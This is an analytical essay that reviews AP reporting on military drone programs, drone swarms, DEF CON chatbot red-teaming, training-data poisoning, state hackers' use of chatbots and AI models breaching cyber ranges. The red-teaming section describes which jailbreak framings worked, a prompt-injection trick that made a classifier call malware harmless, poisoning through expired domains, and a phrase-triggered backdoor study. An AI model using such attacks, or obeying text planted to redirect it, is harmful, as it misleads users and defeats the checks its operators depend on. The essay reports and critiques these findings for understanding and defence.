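Rosenberg reported in *First Replicator unmanned systems delivered to US armed forces* that, according to Hicks, the first Replicator systems reached troops in May 2024. The only one the Pentagon had publicly identified was the Switchblade, which also appears in the Ukraine article. Because the Switchblade is semi-autonomous, it did not require the hard decisions about lethal autonomy that Bajak expected Replicator to force.

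Two years after the launch, officials said they had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. That was far short of the goal of having thousands in the field by August 2025. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported some of the reasons. DroneXL (2025) relayed that some systems had failed repeatedly in testing. Others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity, and some were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon picked them, according to a summary in Responsible Statecraft. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones at once, arguably the hardest part of the plan.

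The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole portfolio in late 2025 to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. The group had $225.9 million in the 2026 budget, but the headline of Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) suggests that spending plans soon grew much larger. The group leads work on larger attack drones, while a separate effort called Drone Dominance buys small ones. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon plans to spend roughly $1 billion on the small drones over two years. A program to buy defenses against drones still uses the Replicator name.

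Hicks and Sherman argue that the core of Replicator endures. They quote the head of US forces in the Pacific, who answered a question about it in December 2025 with a line from *Young Frankenstein*, "It's alive." Hicks and Sherman are defending their own work, but the later reorganizations mostly support their claim. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's drone efforts together. It is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The US still wants cheap drones in large numbers, but more than three years after Hicks announced Replicator, it has not settled who should run the effort.

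### The race for drone swarms

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate through software under one or a few human controllers. In *Competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race*, Bajak (April 12, 2024) reported that American and Chinese planners imagined hundreds or even thousands of air and sea drones fighting together. Some would scout while others attacked, and some could switch objectives mid-mission as programmed, without a direct order.

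A Pentagon spokesman would not say how many drones one person might control, so Bajak looked for evidence in exercises. At Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in late 2021, a single operator supervised more than 100 cheap air and land drones in a mock urban battle. At Fort Moore, Georgia, in 2023, one person managed a swarm of 45 for two and a half hours after only 20 minutes of training. Julie Adams, an Oregon State University robotics professor who has worked on swarms with the US military, called this "a pleasant surprise." Bajak asked whether the operator played video games and reported that he did, and that he had a virtual reality headset at home.

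These results show that one person can supervise a swarm, at least on a training ground. They also suggest that each drone gets little attention, since two and a half hours divided among 45 drones is about three minutes per drone for the entire exercise. An operator could perhaps approve a handful of attacks in that time, but could not watch every drone look for a target, as a Switchblade operator does. This is probably the best support in either article for the claim that people will end up as supervisors.

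China's evidence was weaker. Its military claimed that dozens of drones had "self-healed" after jamming cut their communications. According to an official documentary, they regrouped, guided themselves and blew up their target unaided. If accurate, this was a fully autonomous attack, though in a demonstration rather than combat. Bajak attributed the claim carefully and had no independent confirmation. The experts he asked disagreed on whether China or the US was ahead. Adam Bry, head of the American drone maker Skydio, thought China led in hardware and the US in software, while Scharre considered them roughly equal.

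The case for building American drone swarms is that they would deter China from invading Taiwan, which it claims. The CIA director had said that Xi Jinping had told his military to "be ready by 2027" to invade, though Bajak cautioned that this did not make an invasion likely. If the US could send more cheap drones than China could shoot down, the reasoning goes, China would expect losses too heavy to justify invading. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, objected that if the US went "full speed ahead," China would most likely speed up too. Officials on both sides partly confirmed his point. US officials said they had no choice but to keep pace with Beijing, and Chinese officials said AI weapons were inevitable, so China needed them as well.

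Replicator could both deter China and accelerate an arms race, and much depends on whether the drones arrive. Beijing can react to an announcement immediately, but an announcement alone deters very little. By 2025 the program had come close to bringing the US the drawbacks Hartung described without much of the benefit, although there is no direct evidence of how China responded to it.

Like Walsh, Bajak compared drones with nuclear weapons, writing in the AP's own voice that drone technology would be far more difficult to contain. Because swarming depends on software, "rogue nations and militants" might acquire it easily and cheaply. Even the Pentagon had difficulty getting software to run a large mixed swarm under Replicator, but software that is very hard to write can still be easy to copy. The analysts Bajak consulted feared that China might supply the technology to repressive countries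 or that someone might steal it, and in either case the recipients would not have to develop it themselves.

There was little diplomacy to slow these developments. Bajak reported in November that China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed a US-initiated declaration on the responsible use of military AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to set up working groups on AI safety, but US officials would not say whether the groups would discuss drone swarms.

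Military analysts, drone makers and researchers told Bajak that fully capable, combat-ready swarms were about five years away, or around 2029, though breakthroughs could come sooner. It is still unclear whether that forecast will prove right. Vincent wrote in September 2026 that drone swarms had been "playing out" in the Middle East and in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but people often use the word for any large number of drones attacking together. A mass attack with a separate pilot for each drone is not a swarm in the stricter sense. Anduril says its software already lets one operator command a team of drones that hunt together, which is closer to that sense, but this is the company's own description of its product.

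Swarms will also make the directive's rules harder to apply. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm after a particular formation of enemy tanks. This seems to count as semi-autonomous, because a person has selected a specific group of targets. But if the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives and the drones start searching the area for vehicles that might have belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that a human chose what the drones hit, or whether anyone could hold the commander responsible if they hit the wrong thing.

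## Chatbot security, state hackers and the intelligence agencies

In August 2023, Bajak covered a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where competitors spent three days red-teaming eight leading large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. The White House and the companies that made the models backed the contest, which the AP called the first independent red-teaming of several models at once.

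Insurance Journal printed an early version of the story that gives the number of competitors as 3,500, while the version in Fortune gives 2,200. The lower number is probably right, since it also appears in coverage of the results the following spring.

### Why chatbots are hard to patch

Bajak's main argument was that the flaws would take time and millions of dollars to fix, because security had been "an afterthought" in training the models. He stated this in the AP's own voice, but a US government commission on AI had already used the word "afterthought" in 2021. The Fortune version quotes the commission, but the Insurance Journal version leaves out that support.

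When a hacker finds a flaw in an ordinary program, an engineer can usually trace it to particular lines of code, rewrite them and check that the attack no longer works. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, with no line that forbids help with phishing. Developers can train the model further on requests it should refuse, but this only makes a bad answer less likely. A reworded request may still get through, and the extra training can also make the model refuse harmless questions.

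Language models also receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, and can confuse the two. Tom Bonner of the security firm HiddenLayer got a Google system to label malware harmless by adding a reassuring sentence to the malware. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, told the AP it was tempting to pretend that developers could build these models and then "patch them into submission." Bruce Schneier compared the state of chatbot security to that of computer security 30 years earlier.

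The companies replied that security and safety were top priorities. A month before, they had promised the White House to open their models to outside scrutiny. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, which supplied one of the eight models, conceded that understanding their capabilities and safety was "sort of an open area of scientific inquiry." Bonner said that without regulation companies could hide serious hacks and were doing so. His firm sells protection for AI systems, so he had a reason to stress the danger, though Sellitto's answer hardly contradicts him.

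The organizers published the results in April 2024, about two months later than Bajak expected. Competitors got a model to break its rules or reveal sensitive information in 2,702 conversations, or 15.5% of the total, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules*. Asking a chatbot to play along with a story or a role often worked, but telling it to ignore its previous instructions failed all 580 times. In their report, the organizers said the hard part was telling an attack from acceptable use, since there is nothing wrong with asking for a story.

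The 15.5% includes both serious failures and fairly trivial ones. One competitor got a chatbot to state Florida's economic output in the year 2500, which is a fault but a minor security problem. The rules became stricter the next year. According to CSET (2024), a technology policy center at Georgetown University, competitors at DEF CON 2024 tested a single model against its published description and had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad answer. Some of the 2023 successes would probably have failed that test, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt.

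CSET also noticed that the meaning of "red-teaming" was changing. Most people at the convention's AI events used the term to mean typing hostile prompts, whereas traditional security testers would also attack the software and networks around the model. A model that handles hostile prompts well can still run on a badly protected server.

### The $60 poisoning example

Bajak also covered data poisoning, which means planting bad material in the data an AI system learns from. He reported that researchers had found that "corrupting just 0.01% of a model was enough to spoil it", at a cost of as little as $60. He wrote that they had waited for some websites to expire, then bought the domains and "posted bad data on them."

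The study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), differs from this description in several ways. The 0.01% is a share of a dataset, not of a model. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone training on them has to download the pictures. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. Whoever buys such a domain can choose the images that later downloaders receive, but can't change the captions. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each.

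The researchers bought expired domains, six for each dataset they monitored, but posted no bad data. Their server returned a "not found" error and logged the requests. From those logs, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of one dataset and trained a model on it. The model misidentified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, meant to get a harmless picture flagged as indecent, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

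"Spoil" is therefore too strong, because the errors were limited to chosen pictures. The researchers also picked the images for the attack that worked from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, not $60. But the article understated the danger in one respect, because a thousand images were only 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of the share Bajak gave.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none. Their remedy was to publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so that downloaders could reject any file that had changed. This check also rejects images that someone has harmlessly resized. Six of the ten datasets adopted the fingerprints, but three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had none.

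Later work suggests that the number of planted documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could create a hidden flaw in both a small language model and one more than 20 times larger. The flaw was mild, making the model produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase, and nobody has shown that the same number of documents could create a more dangerous one. But if the number needed stays roughly constant as models grow, training on more data gives less protection than one would expect.

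Safeguards against hostile prompts have improved more clearly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests where attackers tried to persuade it to give forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs automated attacks against its models and retries those that worked in earlier rounds. These tests are not comparable with the DEF CON contest, and an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed against the newer model.

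Some of the protection is now outside the model. OpenAI monitors high-risk users across several conversations and applies stricter limits to them. This partly addresses the DEF CON organizers' problem, because a request that looks innocent alone may look different after 20 others. It is also more or less the "special security apparatus on the side" that McGraw warned against relying on in 2023.

### What Microsoft caught state hackers doing

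In February 2024, Microsoft announced that it and its partner OpenAI had caught government hackers using their models. *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (Bajak, 2024) reported that the main users were Iran and North Korea, and to a lesser extent Russia and China.

The hackers used the models mostly for routine tasks. The North Korean group Kimsuky researched foreign think tanks and drafted text that it could use in deceptive emails. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also wrote such emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website, and sought help with software errors and avoiding detection. Fancy Bear, a unit of Russian military intelligence, researched satellites and radar. One Chinese group explored how the models might help with its technical work, and another used them much like a search engine. Microsoft said it had disabled all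 the accounts.

The hackers gained little. Microsoft called what it had seen "early-stage, incremental moves", and OpenAI said GPT-4 added little to what hackers could already do with public tools that did not use AI. Bajak included both statements but left out two details that make the threat look smaller still. Microsoft (2024) wrote that it had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored, and that the model refused when one of the Chinese groups asked for help with possibly malicious code. A later version of the AP story, published by Euronews as *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, China and Russia starting to use generative* (2024), adds that unnamed cybersecurity researchers expected the limited gain "to change".

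Microsoft could see only the use of models that it or OpenAI controlled, so its findings would not include a group running a free model on its own computers. Microsoft also identified the hackers itself, and outsiders could not check those identifications. In a later AP report on Microsoft's findings, published in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, Russia, China and Iran denied using cyber operations for espionage or disruption.

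Microsoft stood to gain from presenting the threat as real but under control, because it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and also sold security products. The blog post announcing the findings promoted one of those products, Copilot for Security. McGraw asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create." Bajak was right to include this complaint, though Microsoft's financial interest does not make the findings false and, if anything, the company played them down.

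Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, said in the article that AI might pose no obvious immediate threat but would eventually become one of the most powerful weapons in every military's offense.

### What the models could do by December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a small, weakly defended company. That December, the institute reported results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

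The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI's 2024 description of GPT-4 as offering "limited, incremental" help no longer fits its best models.

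The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the top "Elite" class.

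Real attackers are using AI more, though mostly in less impressive ways. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at a record rate in September 2026, but attacks had not yet risen to match. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using agent software that others had written for red-teaming, often with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups used the most prominent of these tools.

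The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that good basic security would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The tools find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They are also easy to detect, at least for now, so the lack of a security team in the Zero Energy test is a fairly important omission.

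OpenAI and Microsoft can disable a hacker's account, as they did in 2024, but this doesn't work against a hacker who downloads an open model and runs it elsewhere. Reports from the companies that own the leading models therefore probably now miss much of what state hackers do with AI.

### The spy agencies' own AI

Bajak's last AI articles, in May 2024, were about American intelligence agencies using generative AI. The main one, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024), opens with a 2019 operation called Sable Spear. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, collected and analyzed unclassified data on illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking. It found twice as many companies engaged in illegal or suspicious trade as analysts working without AI had found, and 400% more people.

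These results may be less impressive than they sound. "Suspicious" is a broad term, and the article does not say how many of the extra names turned out to be traffickers. The named source, Brian Drake, coordinated the project as the Defense Intelligence Agency's director of AI, so he had reason to be proud of it.

It is also unclear how much generative AI contributed to the success. In the main article, Bajak reports that Rhombus used it to write summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases. That would save work, but it is a different task from finding the suspects. In *Takeaways*, the shorter version, he writes that the company used the technology to uncover the trafficking itself. The longer account is more specific and probably more reliable.

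Rhombus made another claim that is hard to assess. Bajak wrote, without attributing it, that the company had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance "with 80% certainty." One correct forecast is little evidence of whether 80% was the right probability. Judging that would require a long list of the company's forecasts, including the wrong ones. American officials were also worried by then, and CIA director William Burns flew to Moscow in early November 2021 to warn against an invasion.

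Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a chatbot the CIA had built with models from several companies. It worked on open-source data, which is unclassified and either public or for sale. Osiris wrote summaries with notes on their sources, and analysts could then ask it questions. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, called it "an absolute home run" in his AP interview, carried by SecurityWeek as *Insider Q&A*, and said the most important use was summarizing more news than anyone could read.

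Mulchandani said people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend." He meant this at least half as a compliment, because a drunk friend in a bar can say something that pushes you out of your usual way of thinking, and the models' inventions could help with brainstorming in the same way. He would not yet use them for precise mathematics or to design an airplane, and he worried that they could be biased and get stuck on one line of thought. Fortune's headline attributed the comparison to the agencies in general and made it sound like a warning.

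The interviewer was harsher, asking a question that described generative AI as "about as sophisticated as an elementary school student." Mulchandani did not address the comparison. It was already debatable in 2024, and it would fit poorly for a model that can break into a hardened network by itself.

Former intelligence officers worried more about error. Zachery Tyson Brown, who had worked in defense intelligence, compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle. A model that predicts likely text from its data seems badly suited to an opponent who deliberately plants false data. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director of analysis at the CIA, doubted that any president would accept a conclusion because "the black box just told me so." But she thought war-gaming would be the technology's "killer app."

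Personal information is hard to remove from a chatbot for the same reason that chatbots are hard to patch. A clerk can delete a person's details from a known place in a database, but a language model may have absorbed them into billions of numbers during training. John Beieler, who led AI work for the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that nobody could remove one piece of information from a model and guarantee that it was gone. This is also a legal problem, because US agencies face limits on what they may hold about Americans. Mulchandani said that the CIA often keeps sets of data apart for legal rather than security reasons, which makes it harder to connect them to one AI system.

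Mulchandani would not say whether the CIA used generative AI for anything major on classified networks, so the public could judge only Osiris, which was used on the least sensitive material. Microsoft had just begun offering GPT-4 for top-secret networks, but it still needed accreditation.

The agencies have since become more open about such use, though they still disclose few details. In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for national security customers and said that agencies were already using them in classified settings. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was partly about domestic mass surveillance, a more direct threat to privacy than the one Beieler described. The models' role in analysis has probably grown too, now that they can nearly draft reports for analysts to review, as the expert on Good Morning America described. In 2024, Mulchandani made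 it a condition that analysts be able to show with certainty where each piece of information came from. That may be harder for a reviewer who did not gather the material than for an analyst who wrote the draft.
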